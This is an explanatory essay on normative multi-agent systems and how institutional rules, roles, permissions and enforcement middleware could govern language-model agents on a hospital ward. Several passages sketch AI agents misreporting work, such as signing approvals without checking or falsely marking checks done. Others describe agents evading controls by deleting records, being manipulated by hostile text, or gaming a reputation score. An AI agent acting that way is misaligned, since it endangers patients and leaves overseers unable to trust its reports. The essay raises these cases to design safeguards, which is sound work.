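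They present this as the solution, but their rules do not cover the disputed zone. It is not secure, because it has had 1,000 inhabitants from the start, but it does not count as insecure either, because it is in the preventive phase and there is no electrical danger. None of the four norms applies, so still nobody has to evacuate it. This is probably an oversight, since elsewhere the article lists having more than 500 inhabitants among the conditions that make a zone insecure. Adding a count-as rule to that effect would close the gap and make the firefighters responsible for the zone.

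Whether they should have it depends on staff and risk, and can't be settled by choosing a notation. A town with few firefighters might prefer to send the mayor's teams to crowded zones that are otherwise safe. The institution also has to decide whether a status should survive a change in the facts. Under the merged rule, a zone that starts with 300 inhabitants and fills up to 1,000 remains secure, while a zone that had 1,000 all along does not become secure. That may be sensible, because it avoids a change of command halfway through an evacuation, but someone should choose it deliberately. De Brito and colleagues suggest that agents with the necessary authority could write new count-as rules during the crisis to handle disagreements that nobody foresaw.

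### What the prototype demonstrated

The work shows that the notation can express both views, the merged definition and the switch of duties when a zone moves from the preventive to the emergency phase, but not that the platform improves evacuations. De Brito, Thévin and colleagues (2016) describe only a prototype in *Institution artificielle située pour une aide à la régulation*, a French version of the article. They look for inconsistencies between rules at the design stage and leave detection during a crisis to future work. Their example begins with 300 inhabitants in the town centre and 400 in an industrial zone, both below the limit, so it does not expose the gap in the merged rules.

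The published rules also contain slips. In the English article, the firefighters' rule counts a zone as secure only if it is already secure, so no zone could become secure. The French version has "or" where the English has "and", so a secure zone would stay secure after a power line fell into the street.

A related prototype did detect a conflict while it was running. In *Evaluating Plans and Human Response Using a Normative Multi-Agent System*, Thévin, Dugdale and colleagues (2016) worked with a risk institute in Grenoble and used a real city's emergency plan. In one scripted scenario, the support cell declared a ten-year flood based on the height of the river, while the logistic cell declared a five-year flood based on overflow at one spot. The two declarations called for different plans, but the rules allowed only one plan at a time, so the software flagged the conflict for the mayor to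 settle.

This system used norms about roles and missions instead of count-as rules, and its interface was unfinished, so the results appeared only as program output. Thévin (2016), in *A normative multi-agent system for evaluative support to human-machine collaboration*, later evaluated the wider system by modelling the procedures of a crisis exercise and working through a situation from a real training exercise. Neither tests the count-as layer in an actual emergency.

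### Classifying and creating

Some logicians would say that the count-as layer does less than it seems to, because count-as rules only classify. Sileno, Boer and van Engers discuss this view in *Revisiting Constitutive Rules*, using an example from the logician Davide Grossi. A regulation bans vehicles from public parks and counts anything that transports people or goods as a vehicle. Bicycles transport people, so the ban covers them. Here "vehicle" is shorthand for a description that the ban could have used instead. If every count-as rule worked this way, institutional facts would be ordinary facts under more convenient names.

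Sileno and colleagues reply with the example of an auction, where raising a hand counts as making a bid. The bid still stands after the bidder lowers the hand, so the rule has created something that outlasts the event, and "bid" cannot be a label for the position of the hand.

A defender of the classification view could say that "bid" describes the bidder's history as someone who raised a hand and has not yet been outbid. This reply is logically sound. The software would have to store the event to track that history, but the stored entry would do everything a bid does, so the reply also succeeds for a designer.

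Sileno and colleagues accept that many count-as rules only classify. They represent these with ordinary if-then rules, and represent rules that create official facts with Petri nets, diagrams in which an event removes markers from some places and adds markers to others. They add that official facts "supervene" on brute ones, meaning that official facts cannot change unless something in the physical world has changed too. Testers can use this to find software faults, such as an order that becomes approved when no event in the log accounts for it.

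The crisis rules include both kinds. The rule for "secure" classifies, because the status depends on the phase of the crisis and ends when the phase changes. The rule for "electrically dangerous" works like the bid, since the danger becomes official once a firefighter puts an alert token on the town centre.

The difference matters most when someone makes a mistake. If the reported phase was wrong, correcting it also corrects the status. But a created fact persists until a rule ends it, and the crisis rules include none for cancelling an alert. If a firefighter places the token by accident, the danger remains official until that person stops being a firefighter. Likewise, if the hospital's pharmacist agent approves an order and then discovers an allergy, the approval stands unless the hospital has a rule for withdrawing it.

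### When official facts go wrong

De Brito and colleagues assume that reliable interfaces connect the institution to its environment. If a faulty data feed reports the preventive phase when the town centre is already in an emergency, the town centre counts as secure, so the mayor must send in the untrained teams and the firefighters must keep out. If everyone obeys, the software records no violation, because it has applied its rules correctly to false data. A later correction changes the status immediately, but the teams may already be in the floodwater.

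Missing data can have the same effect, because this software too treats missing facts as false. A fallen cable does not officially count as a danger until a firefighter places the token. The published rules provide such an alert only for the town centre, so the industrial zone could never officially become electrically dangerous. When lives depend on a status, a designer could require two independent sources, or treat a zone as insecure until someone confirms it is safe. The 2019 model also helps by storing each status with the element that carries it, so people can trace which statuses depended on a bad reading.

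The same event can also have different meanings depending on who causes it. A launch token on the town centre is a command to evacuate if the mayor places it, and an evacuation if a firefighter does. This becomes a problem if one person holds both positions. The model allows an event to carry several statuses, and the published rules do not stop the mayor from also checking in at the fire brigade's table. If the zone is secure, the mayor's token would then both fulfil the duty to command an evacuation and break the ban on evacuations by firefighters. Such double positions do occur in planning, as in another scenario from Thévin and colleagues, where the mayor has duties in two organisations and is not fully aware of all of them. To prevent the conflict, the designer could give the two acts different tokens or forbid anyone to hold both positions.

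The hardest failure to fix is one where a sign is present but the thing it stands for is not. In an example from De Brito and colleagues, Bob is the mayor and Tom, Jim and Ana are firefighters. In this version, the mayor's duty is to evacuate secure zones, not just to command their evacuation.

1. The town centre is in the preventive phase and has 200 inhabitants, so it is secure and Bob must evacuate it.
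2. Bob places a token, which counts as the evacuation, and his duty is fulfilled.
3. The town centre nevertheless has 50 inhabitants. The phase changes to emergency, the zone becomes insecure, and each firefighter must now evacuate it.
4. Tom places a token and Jim sends a message. Both acts count as evacuations, so both men have done their duty.
5. The phase returns to preventive. Ana has done neither, so she is in violation.

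The software has recorded three evacuations without checking whether anyone left, so Bob could have met his duty by placing the token and doing nothing else. But Ana is in violation even if Tom and Jim emptied the whole district, because the model requires each person to perform their duty personally.

An approval does not have this problem, because the signature itself makes an order approved. An evacuation consists of people leaving, and a token is only a report that they have left. The designer could rename the event "evacuation reported" and add a state, "evacuated", that holds only when a count finds nobody in the zone. Bob's token would then not be enough to establish that the zone was evacuated. Ana would also not be in violation if her colleagues had emptied the zone, because in the model a duty to bring about a state ends for everyone once the state holds, whoever achieved it.

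The pharmacist agent's signature creates the approval, but it is only the agent's report that it compared the dose with the patient's weight and kidney function. If the agent signs without making the comparison, the order still counts as checked, the drawer opens, and every norm in the system is satisfied. The hospital can reduce this risk by having separate software recalculate the safe dose from the patient's chart and by not counting the signature as approval if the ordered dose is higher.

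## Roles, permissions and the power to change official facts

An order on the ward becomes approved when the pharmacist agent signs it, but not when the prescribing agent enters the same words. The pharmacist agent has an institutional power, the capacity to create or change an institutional fact, which the prescribing agent lacks. In 1996 Jones and Sergot explained such powers through count-as rules that apply to an act only if a designated agent performs it, often one in a particular role. For example, a chairperson can close a meeting by declaring it closed, but nobody else can close it by saying the same words.

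### Ability, permission, power and obligation

An agent can have the power to change an official fact without having permission to do so. Artikis and Sergot illustrate this in *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* with an example that Jones and Sergot took from the logician David Makinson. A church forbids its priests to marry a member to a non-member unless both promise to raise their children in its faith. If a priest marries a couple without that promise, the church may punish him, but the marriage is still valid. Jones and Sergot added that a priest too ill to hold the ceremony still has the power to marry people, although he is unable to use it.

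Ability, permission, power and obligation can therefore come apart, and each mismatch can occur on the ward.

| The agent has | But lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Permission | The prescribing agent can open charts from other wards, which the hospital forbids. |
| Ability | Power | The prescribing agent can type "approved" in an order's notes, but this does not count as approval. |
| Permission | Ability | The dispensing agent may release an approved dose, but the drawer is jammed. |
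| Permission | Power | A trial agent may enter practice approvals, which have no effect. |
| Power | Ability | The pharmacist agent's approvals count, but its server is down. |
| Power | Permission | The pharmacist agent also writes orders at night. Its approvals count for all orders, but it must not approve its own. |
| Power | Obligation | A backup agent can approve orders but does not have to. |
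| Obligation | Ability | A check is due at 10:30, and the order record is offline until 11:00. |
| Obligation | Power | The hospital has suspended the pharmacist agent's power to approve, but an order still awaits its check. |
| Obligation | Permission | The pharmacist agent must check an order within 30 minutes but must not do so before the kidney result arrives. |

The software can ignore a signature on an order if the agent that signed it lacked the power to do so. If the agent had that power but was forbidden to sign the order, the hospital has a valid approval even though the agent broke a rule by signing.

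Artikis and Sergot show the effects of this choice in an online marketplace based on NetBill, a protocol for selling digital goods. Merchants are permitted to send each consumer up to ten unsolicited price quotes. In one version of the rules, merchants have the power to quote to any consumer. An eleventh unsolicited quote is forbidden but valid, so the consumer can accept it and hold the merchant to the price, and the merchant may be fined. In another version, merchants have the power to quote only when a consumer has asked. Unsolicited quotes within the limit are permitted but have no official effect, so they serve only as advertisements.

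It makes sense to let a forbidden act stand when undoing it would hurt people who relied on it, like the married couple or the consumer. This reason hardly applies when an agent approves its own opioid order, and the patient might receive the dose before anyone notices the breach. The hospital should therefore remove the power as well as the permission, by not counting a signature as approval when the signer also wrote the order.

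Giving an agent a duty without the power to fulfil it is usually a design mistake. In the marketplace, a suspended consumer loses the power to accept quotes but must still pay its debts, which is reasonable because it can still make payments. A suspended pharmacist agent, however, would still have a duty to check orders even though its checks no longer counted, so the hospital should reassign its open orders when it suspends the agent.

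### Roles and their holders

A role is a position with its own duties, permissions and powers, whoever holds it. If the hospital gives the pharmacist role the power to approve, it can replace one vendor's agent with another's by changing a single assignment. Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, note that roles are more stable than their holders because an organisation's activities change less often than its staff. The paper also distinguishes authority from competence. A person may be competent to head several departments but have the job of heading only one. The prescribing agent may know as much pharmacology as the pharmacist agent and still have no power to approve.

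The institution also needs rules for gaining and losing roles. In Artikis and Sergot's marketplace, an agent applies for a role to an authority, which can admit new consumers only while there are at most two for every merchant. Applicants must meet conditions that others can verify without looking inside the agent, such as a bank balance of at least 1,000. A merchant cannot resign while it has open quotes or owes goods, because leaving would let it escape its obligations.

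Their sample run includes such an attempt. An agent accepts a quote of 23 for a book, although it cannot afford this and the rules forbid it to accept. It then tries to resign as a consumer, but the resignation has no effect because the agent has not paid. It sends only 13 and loses the consumer role at the deadline.

Artikis and Sergot also allow an institution to suspend a role holder that stops meeting the conditions. This could be useful for language-model agents, because a vendor may change the underlying model overnight. The hospital could require every pharmacist agent to pass a test on invented orders, and suspend the agent after each model change until it passes again.

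### Joining roles to work in MOISE+

MOISE+ is a language for describing organisations of agents. It links roles to the work their holders should do. A description has three parts (Boissier and Hübner, 2009, *A Framework for Normative MultiAgent Organisations*). The structure lists the roles and groups, with the minimum and maximum number of agents in each role. The function breaks a collective goal into smaller goals and bundles these into missions. The deontic part specifies which roles may or must commit to which missions.

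*Organisation Oriented Programming with Moise+ at the system and agent levels* (Hübner, 2009) illustrates this with a group that writes a paper. The table shows this example next to one way of describing the ward.

| Part | Writing a paper | The ward |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | One editor; one to five writers | One to three prescribers; one or two pharmacists; one dispenser |
| Function | Title, abstract and section titles; then the sections; then the conclusion and references | Order; then check; then release |
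| Duties and permissions | The editor may manage the paper; writers must help write it and compile the references | Prescribers may write orders; pharmacists must check them; the dispenser must release approved doses |

A goal is "waiting" until the goals before it have been achieved, and then becomes "possible". Agents that have committed to a mission have no duty to achieve its goals until these are possible, so a writer is not at fault for an unwritten section while the section titles are missing. In Hübner's sample run, the editor is permitted but not obliged to manage the paper, so he could decline without breaking any norm, and the writers would be unable to start. A designer should look for goals that everyone else depends on and make sure that some role is obliged to pursue them.

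The software that runs a MOISE+ organisation blocks some violations and only records others. It blocks an agent from taking a role that does not belong to the group, already has its maximum number of holders, or is incompatible with a role the agent holds. Two roles are incompatible unless the designer has declared them compatible. This default is safer because, if the designer forgets to declare two roles compatible, the software keeps an agent out of a role rather than letting it hold two that conflict. The software also blocks an agent from committing to a mission if the mission is full or the agent has no role in the responsible group.

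Boissier and Hübner leave the other norms open to violation, including the ban on taking a mission that one's role does not permit. On the ward, the prescribing agent could commit to the pharmacist's mission if a place was free. Because agents themselves mark goals as achieved, it could then report the check as done, which would make it possible to release the dose. The software would record a breach, but the dispensing agent would still acquire a duty to release an unchecked dose. To prevent this, the software has to apply the hospital's count-as rule for checks before it accepts the goal as achieved.

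### Comparison with role-based access control

Most organisations know roles from role-based access control, a method of deciding who can use which data and functions. The basic model of Sandhu and colleagues has a set of users U, a set of roles R and a set of permissions P. One relation, UA ⊆ U × R, assigns users to roles, and another, PA ⊆ P × R, assigns permissions to roles. A user opens a session s and activates some of their roles. The session then has every permission that belongs to at least one active role:

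permissions(s) = ⋃ {p | (p, r) ∈ PA}, for all r in roles(s).

Sandhu and colleagues treat users as people for simplicity, but note that the concept can include robots and other autonomous agents.

"Permission" means something different in role-based access control than in a norm. An agent that lacks permission under a norm can often still perform the act and so violate the norm, whereas in role-based access control the operation fails. Access-control permissions are therefore closer to ability in the table of mismatches, or to power if the operation creates an official fact.

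The model also leaves out duties. Sandhu and colleagues considered including them but decided they needed further research. They also exclude control over sequences of operations, such as the steps that turn a purchase request into a purchase order, and suggest adding it as a separate layer. Role-based access control can ensure that only pharmacists sign approvals, but it cannot by itself express that a pharmacist must sign within 30 minutes, that approval must come before release, or what should follow a missed deadline. MOISE+ covers duties and the order of goals, but blocks less. The hospital could sensibly use access control for the signature and the drawer, and norms with deadlines for the work leading up to them.

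In *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed roles and yes-or-no access decisions are too rigid for language-model agents. In their example, a senior manager and a junior analyst both ask an agent to summarise a financial report. The manager receives detailed figures, while the analyst receives a general overview without client names. Li and colleagues want the agent to make such judgements as part of its own reasoning, based on the relationship, the setting and the purpose of the request.

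They offer a proposal but no experiment, and part of their argument counts against the proposal. They warn that hostile text can manipulate an agent's main model, so they want a separate component to decide on access. Graded answers make sense for information, which an agent can shorten or mask, but a fixed rule is better for a drug drawer, which is either open or closed.

### Separation of duties

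Making roles incompatible applies an old accounting principle, the separation of duties. Organisations separate duties so that no individual has enough authority to commit fraud alone (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001, *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*). For instance, an organisation may forbid one person to both request and approve spending. Separating duties can also catch honest mistakes, which probably matter more on the ward.

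Ferraiolo and colleagues define a static rule by a set of roles and a number n, where no user may hold n or more of those roles. For the set {prescriber, pharmacist, dispenser}, n = 2 prevents any agent from holding two of the roles. With n = 3, an agent could still be both prescriber and pharmacist, and could approve its own orders. A dynamic rule is looser because it lets an agent hold two conflicting roles as long as it doesn't activate both in the same session. The agent could then write an order as a prescriber, log out, and approve it as a pharmacist.

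A small hospital might have only one agent available at night and be unable to separate the roles. It could instead apply the rule to each order, so that nobody signs an order they wrote. The agent could then hold both roles and approve the doctors' orders, but someone else would have to approve its own. The software would need a reliable record of who wrote each order.

These rules can fail without any agent breaking them. The compatibility test that Hübner describes covers only the roles an agent holds within one group, so an agent might be a prescriber in the ward's group and a pharmacist in the pharmacy's. The rules also require separate accounts but not separate owners. If one company ran the prescribing and pharmacist agents on the same model, the second signature might not be an independent check. Sandhu and colleagues also point out that the administrator who assigns the roles can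 configure the system in a way that violates the principle.

### Delegation

Suppose the hospital pharmacy hires an outside service to cover the night shift. The pharmacy could pass on the power to approve orders, the power to appoint agents that approve orders, or the duty to check orders on time, but each has to be passed on separately. If the pharmacy passes on only the power to approve, its own pharmacist agent will still be in violation when the service misses a deadline. A service that receives only the power to appoint can choose the night agents but cannot approve orders itself.

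Bandmann, Dam and Sadighi Firozabadi, in *Constrained Delegation*, designed a system for this last kind of case. Organisation A owns sensitive documents and wants organisation B to manage the right to read them, but B must not read them itself. An earlier public-key scheme could not guarantee this, because anyone who could pass on a right could also pass it to a new key of their own.

The solution attaches a pattern to each delegation. In the pattern B₀B*A, the right first goes to a trusted team in B, called B₀, then passes through zero or more members of B, and ends with a member of A. Only the member at the end of the chain may read the documents. B's staff can therefore pass on the right but can't read the documents themselves, as long as nobody belongs to both organisations.

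A central server checks that each new delegation grants no more than an earlier one, and that its pattern fits within what remains of the earlier pattern. Bandmann and colleagues prove that anyone who holds an authorisation received it through a chain of delegations that meets these conditions. If a₀ is the original authorisation and aᵢ the one at step i, then a₀ ≥ a₁ ≥ … ≥ aₙ, where "≥" means "includes".

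Without this condition, delegation could be used to bypass the limits on the original grant. Suppose the pharmacy lets the night service approve any order except opioids until 6:00, and the service passes this power to an agent for two wards. If delegation could expand authority, the service could authorise the agent to approve opioids, or the agent could authorise the service to do so. With the condition in force, the server rejects both. Bandmann and colleagues leave the withdrawal of delegations to future work, so the hospital would still need a rule for orders that the agent approved shortly before the pharmacy ended the arrangement.

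Delegation can also go wrong if the software checks only who is making a request. If the prescribing agent persuaded the dispensing agent to request an unapproved dose, the request would still pass a check of the dispensing agent's role. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, a digital identity industry group, recommends instead asking for proof that the request is authorised. The drawer's software does this when it looks up the approval.

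### One writer for each part of a shared record

In *Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Shan, Zhang and Liu (2026) apply role-based authority to the shared record of a group of language-model agents. They tested their system on decisions about how urgently to repair security flaws in software. Three agents, based on the models Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, read the same security advisory and propose values for five fields, including how mature the known attacks are, but none of them can write to the shared record.

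The record has four parts. Only the "mapping" agent, which merges the proposals, can write to the evidence part. Only the "controller" agent can write to the inferences, and only the "generator" agent can write to the generated output. The fourth part contains the definitions and the table of who may write where. The software checks each attempted write against this table and logs it. No agent can change the fourth part while the system runs, which is essential because the check would offer little protection if agents could edit the permissions.

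Shan and colleagues prove that a rejected write changes neither the record nor any decision based on it. The proof is short because it assumes that the software does reject the write and that decisions depend only on the record. The researchers then injected 72 writes by roles that lacked authority over the part of the record being changed. The software blocked all 72, but without enforcement they all went through. In a separate test, the software also detected all six cases of tampering. These results confirm that the mechanism works as specified, but they do not show how often agents would attempt forbidden writes, because the researchers supplied those writes.

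An agent authorized to write a field can still enter the wrong value. In one case, two agents reported the attack field as "Confirmed" and the third as "Unknown". A majority vote made the mapping agent write "Confirmed", and the policy then required an immediate repair, although the benchmark's correct answer was to make no decision yet. When the mapping agent wrote "Conflicting" instead, the controller tried every possible value of the field. The policy required different actions for different values, so the controller made no decision.

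The researchers compared several ways of merging the same proposals in 36 cases, 24 with sufficient evidence and 12 in which the system should have declined to decide.

| How the mapping agent merges proposals | Wrongly decided, of 12 | Decided, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Records any disagreement as "Conflicting" | 0 | 17 |
| Takes a majority vote | 1 | 20 |
| Keeps the last proposal to arrive | 2 to 4, depending on the order | 19 to 22 |
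| Lets a single definite value override "Unknown" | 6 | 21 |

Shan and colleagues also prove that the most cautious method can never authorise an action that the others would not. Its advantage over majority voting in this test comes from a single case, and the correct answers came from the same policy that the system applies, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform elsewhere. The drawback of caution is clearer, because somebody has to handle the seven cases that the system could have decided but did not.

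The same approach would suit the ward. If two agents read a patient's weight as 70 kg and a third cannot find it, the record should show the disagreement, and the dose should wait unless it would be safe at any plausible weight. But if the chart is wrong, all three agents may agree on the wrong weight, and the system will accept it. Shan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend checking the evidence separately, which on the ward could mean weighing the patient again.

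## Software that runs an institution

The record that Shan and colleagues built in 2026 needs only a small supporting program that looks up who may write to which part. Software for a market or a hospital ward must also track the progress of each piece of work, who holds which role and who owes what. Between 2000 and 2010, researchers built several systems that can do this for many kinds of institution, because the designer supplies the rules separately and the software only interprets them. The systems differ mainly in how much of the agents' activity passes through them and where they keep the institution's official facts.

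### Electronic institutions

A designer specifies an electronic institution in ISLANDER, a graphical editor. The institution then runs on AMELI, middleware that carries messages between other programs. In *AMELI*, Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004) illustrate both programs with a double auction, a market in which buyers and sellers all name prices.

The basic unit is the scene, a meeting with a fixed protocol between roles. ISLANDER represents it as a graph whose nodes are the states of the conversation. Each arc between states is labelled with a pattern for the message that triggers the move, with blanks for details such as the price. An arc can also have constraints that depend on what agents have already said. For example, once all the bids and offers are in, buyers may accept only the lowest offer. Other arcs have a timeout, which moves the scene to another state if nobody sends a valid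 message in time. The designer also decides how many agents may hold each role and in which states they may enter or leave.

Scenes form a network, and agents move between them through transitions, which check that an agent's role allows the move. Some transitions let each agent choose where to go next, and others make agents wait for one another. In the auction's meeting room, a trade manager matches traders who are interested in the same goods and opens a trade room when there are enough of them. There the traders become buyers and sellers. There is only one meeting room, but many trade rooms can be open at once. Norms can also connect scenes, since what an agent says in one scene may oblige it to do something in another.

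ISLANDER can find some mistakes before any agent arrives. According to *Modeling Agent Institutions* by Fornara, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues, it checks that the designer has declared every role and term, that agents can enter and leave their scenes, and that the conversation can reach every state. It also checks that agents who take on an obligation can reach the scene where it falls due. These checks might still miss the ward's approved but suspended order, because the order can reach that state but can't leave it.

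### One bid in the double auction

When AMELI runs the auction, each outside agent gets a governor, a component that handles all the agent's dealings with the institution. A scene manager runs each open scene, a transition manager controls each transition, and one institution manager admits agents and opens new scenes. Esteva and colleagues call these components agents, but under the definition used here, the components are part of the environment. Outside agents can communicate only with their own governors, so an agent written in any programming language can take part if it can open a channel to its governor.

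In the published sample run, a trade room contains a trade manager, two buyers and two sellers. A buyer called BIGWire tries to order 0 units at €18, and the bid takes the following path:

1. BIGWire sends the bid to its governor and identifies the conversation it belongs to.
2. The governor checks that the request makes sense and forwards it to the trade room's scene manager.
3. The scene manager looks for an arc that leads out of the current state and has a pattern that fits the bid.
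4. It tests the constraints on that arc. An order for 0 units violates one of them, so the scene manager rejects the bid.
5. The governor tells BIGWire that the bid has failed, and why.

The other traders never receive the bid and the auction stays in the same state, although the monitoring screen lists the failed attempt. If BIGWire then made a valid bid, the scene manager would move the auction to its next state and store the quantity and price so that later constraints could use them. It would send the bid to the governors of the agents BIGWire had addressed, and the governors would pass it on to those agents.

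The governors also track obligations, using the rule engine Jess. When a buyer accepts an offer, one rule adds an obligation to pay and creates a second rule, containing the details of that sale, which deletes the obligation once the buyer has paid. Neither rule has a deadline, so a buyer who never pays keeps owing the money. A year later, García-Camino and colleagues wrote rules with deadlines for electronic institutions. The published operation for leaving the institution requires only that an agent has left every scene and transition, not that it has paid its debts. A designer who wanted to stop debtors from leaving, as Artikis and Sergot's marketplace does, would have to require payment on every route to the exit.

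The hospital could run each drug order as a scene with the states "ordered", "approved" and "released". The only arc from "ordered" to "approved" would require a signed approval from the pharmacist role. A note from the prescribing agent that "pharmacy is fine with this one" would not move the order forward, because it would match no arc. The dispensing agent also could not release the dose before approval, because no arc leads directly from "ordered" to "released".

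### Organisational artefacts

AMELI's agents cannot access the components that govern them. Boissier and Hübner object that such a design makes agents passive users of their own organisation. Their alternative, ORA4MAS, keeps the organisation's state in artefacts, which are shared objects that agents can read and operate. Hübner, Boissier and colleagues (2010), in *Instrumenting multi-agent organisations with organisational artifacts and agents*, want agents to help monitor and adapt the organisation. ORA4MAS also spreads the work of managing the organisation over many artefacts, whereas an earlier system for MOISE organisations relied on a single manager component.

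| Artefact | What agents can read | What agents can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation board | The full specification; a list of the other boards | Ask who the members are |
| Group board | Which roles are open; who holds the others | Adopt or leave a role |
| Scheme board | Which missions are open; how far each goal has got | Commit to a mission, leave it, or mark a goal as achieved |
| Normative board | Which norms are active, fulfilled or unfulfilled | Nothing |
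| Reputation board | A score for each agent | Nothing |

When an agent tries to adopt a role, the group board checks the request against the limits on numbers and compatible roles described earlier, then accepts or refuses it. It then notifies the normative board, which updates the agent's obligations and displays them.

Agents can ignore the obligations that the normative board displays. In the MOISE documentation's version of the paper-writing example, two agents, Alice and Carol, are the writers. Carol is programmed to accept any obligation to help write the sections. If the board shows her an obligation to take on another mission, such as the references, she prints a message saying that she is ignoring it. This does no harm if Alice takes on the references, since agents are obliged to commit to a mission only while it has too few members. If nobody took them on, the board would show the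 failure, and another agent would have to decide what to do.

Boissier and Hübner give such decisions to "organisational agents", which monitor the boards and judge whether a lapse deserves a sanction. These agents would have a lot of work on a ward, because ORA4MAS lets agents leave roles and missions at any time. For example, the software would not stop the pharmacist agent from leaving its role with twenty orders unchecked.

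The reputation board gives these agents something to base their judgements on. One part of its score, obedience, is the share of an agent's obligatory goals that it has achieved:

obedience = (obligatory goals achieved) / (all obligatory goals)

An agent that completed 190 of 200 obligatory checks would score 0.95, and so would an agent that merely reported those 190 as done.

Open access to the boards also raises the question of who may operate them. In the 2009 design, agents could only read the normative board. A later version, described in MOISE's *Class NormativeBoard*, also has operations to load a program of norms and to add or remove facts. An agent might escape its duty to check an order by removing the fact that the order exists, so a hospital would have to restrict these operations to trusted components.

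### Norms attached to places and objects

Okuyama, Bordini and da Rocha Costa's *Spatially Distributed Normative Objects* (2006) presents a way to post norms where they apply in a simulated society, much as a library puts up a sign asking for quiet instead of expecting visitors to memorise the city's regulations. In their language, ELMS, the designer marks areas of a grid as "normative places" and puts "normative objects", which work like signs, inside them. An agent that is close enough to a normative object and meets any other conditions, such as holding a certain role, receives the text of the norm and is told where it applies and who issued it.

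A location can also make a vague norm specific. "Be kind to the elderly" is hard for a program to follow or check, but on a bus the norm can become "give up your seat for the elderly".

The main example is a grid of 10 by 10 cells in which agents look for food and can attack one another to get it. An agent owns any food within two cells of it. The designer divides the grid into quarters with different rules:

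- In the upper left, a sign forbids attacks.
- In the upper right, a sign forbids agents to eat food they do not own.
- The lower half has no signs, so agents may attack and eat as they please.

The upper-right sign offers little protection. An agent can attack the owner, take the food, and then legally eat it as its new owner. This mistake is easy to make whenever a norm depends on a status that agents can gain by force or fraud.

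The simulation does not stop agents from breaking norms, even well-written ones. One central process gives agents their perceptions and carries out their actions, so it could check each action against the signs. Okuyama and colleagues chose not to do this because they wanted agents to decide for themselves whether to obey. They also excuse any agent that has not seen the sign. These choices suit a simulation of social behaviour but not an opioid cabinet. A visiting agent could learn the approval rule from a notice there when it needs it, as long as the lock also applies the rule to agents that have not read the notice.

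### A controller beside each agent

Minsky and Ungureanu's law-governed interaction, the oldest of these designs, resembles AMELI without the scene managers. Each agent sends its messages through a controller, a trusted program much like a governor. All the controllers in a group apply the same law, but each does so independently, using only the current event and its agent's control state. The control state is a short list of facts, such as the agent's role and remaining budget, that the agent cannot change itself.

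In the database example from earlier, a client with a budget of three queries might send one as follows:

1. The client sends the query to its controller.
2. The controller finds that the budget is positive, reduces it to two, and forwards the query to the database's controller. It attaches a hash of the law, a short code that would almost certainly be different if the law were different.
3. The database's controller compares this code with the hash of its own law. If they match, it delivers the query.

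If the budget is zero, the client's controller ignores the query. The published law does not require it to explain why, so the client may be left waiting for an answer, whereas BIGWire at least learned that its bid had failed.

Controllers can also act without receiving a message. Under an extended version of the law, a client that makes no query for ten seconds loses its whole budget to the agent that hands out budgets. Minsky and Ungureanu call this an obligation to return the budget, but the client cannot fail to meet it, because the controller takes the budget away when the time is up. A client can therefore lose units soon after receiving them. If it receives five units, then five more after nine seconds, and makes no query, it loses all ten a second later.

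Of these systems, law-governed interaction also handles failure most explicitly. Suppose a client gives two units of its budget to another client whose controller has crashed. The sender's controller registers an exception, an event that reports a failed operation, and the law can then restore the two units. This works if the message is lost, but a sender in a network cannot always tell a lost message from a slow one. If the message arrived after the controller had restored the budget, both clients would have the same two units.

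Minsky and Ungureanu estimated how much time the controllers would add, assuming that a message between distant machines takes 100 milliseconds. If each controller runs on its agent's own machine and takes 1 millisecond per decision, a message takes about 2% longer than it would without control. A central coordinator doubles the time, because each message has to travel between distant machines twice. The controllers Minsky and Ungureanu actually built took 3.5 milliseconds per decision, which would raise the increase from 2% to about 7%.

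But an agent's owner might tamper with a controller that runs on their own machine. If trusted organisations run the controllers elsewhere, each message makes three long trips across the network and takes about three times as long as an uncontrolled one. So unless agents share a controller, distributed control is slower than central control when the hospital has most reason to distrust the agents' owners. An extra fifth of a second hardly matters for agents that take seconds to compose a message.

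A central coordinator also limits traffic. At 2 milliseconds per message, it can handle 500 messages a second, while n separate controllers could together handle about 500n if the traffic were evenly spread. This difference could be decisive for a large marketplace, but a ward with forty open orders would never come near the central coordinator's limit.

The hospital would care more about which facts each controller has. The approval rule works well with separate controllers, because the dispensing agent's controller can store the pharmacist agent's approval and allow the release. But if the pharmacist agent withdraws the approval, the dispensing agent's controller may allow the release before it receives the withdrawal. A limit on a patient's total daily dose is even harder to enforce, because several agents may order drugs for the same patient and no single controller has a record of all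 the orders. Minsky and Ungureanu show that a law can send all such messages to one coordinating agent, but this brings back the central component they wanted to avoid.

### Comparing the designs

The table compares the designs on the questions that a hospital would probably ask first.

| Question | AMELI | ORA4MAS | Normative objects | Law-governed interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What passes through the software? | All messages between agents and all moves between scenes | Operations on the boards; agents can also talk directly | All actions in the simulated world, with no check against the norms | Messages that agents send under the law |
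| What can agents read? | Messages to them, their own obligations, and the state and members of their scenes | The specification, roles, goals and active norms | Signs within range | Messages that the law lets through |
| Where is the state? | In the managers and governors | In the boards | In one central process | In a controller for each agent |
| What happens after a failure? | Timeouts cover silent agents, but the design has no stated procedure for crashed components | No stated procedure | No stated procedure | The law can respond to failed deliveries |
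| What connects it to the outside world? | Messages that stand for physical acts | Links to artefacts that control resources | Nothing, because the world is simulated | Services that accept only messages under the law |

AMELI's components can run on different machines, but Fornara and colleagues call it centralised because all interaction passes through one institutional layer. They mention a peer-to-peer variant as a way to handle more agents. Because the work is divided among components, the effect of a failure would depend on which one crashed. If a governor crashed, one agent would lose contact with the institution, which might lose its record of that agent's obligations. Losing a scene manager would stop one auction, and losing the institution manager would keep out new agents and prevent new auctions.

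The hospital has to decide in advance whether the drawer stays shut or opens when it cannot reach the order record, because none of the four designs can settle this. If the drawer stays shut, a patient in severe pain may have to wait, and if it opens, a patient may get an unchecked dose. A reasonable compromise might be to keep it shut but give a senior nurse a physical key, and to require an entry in the record for each use of the key once the connection returns.

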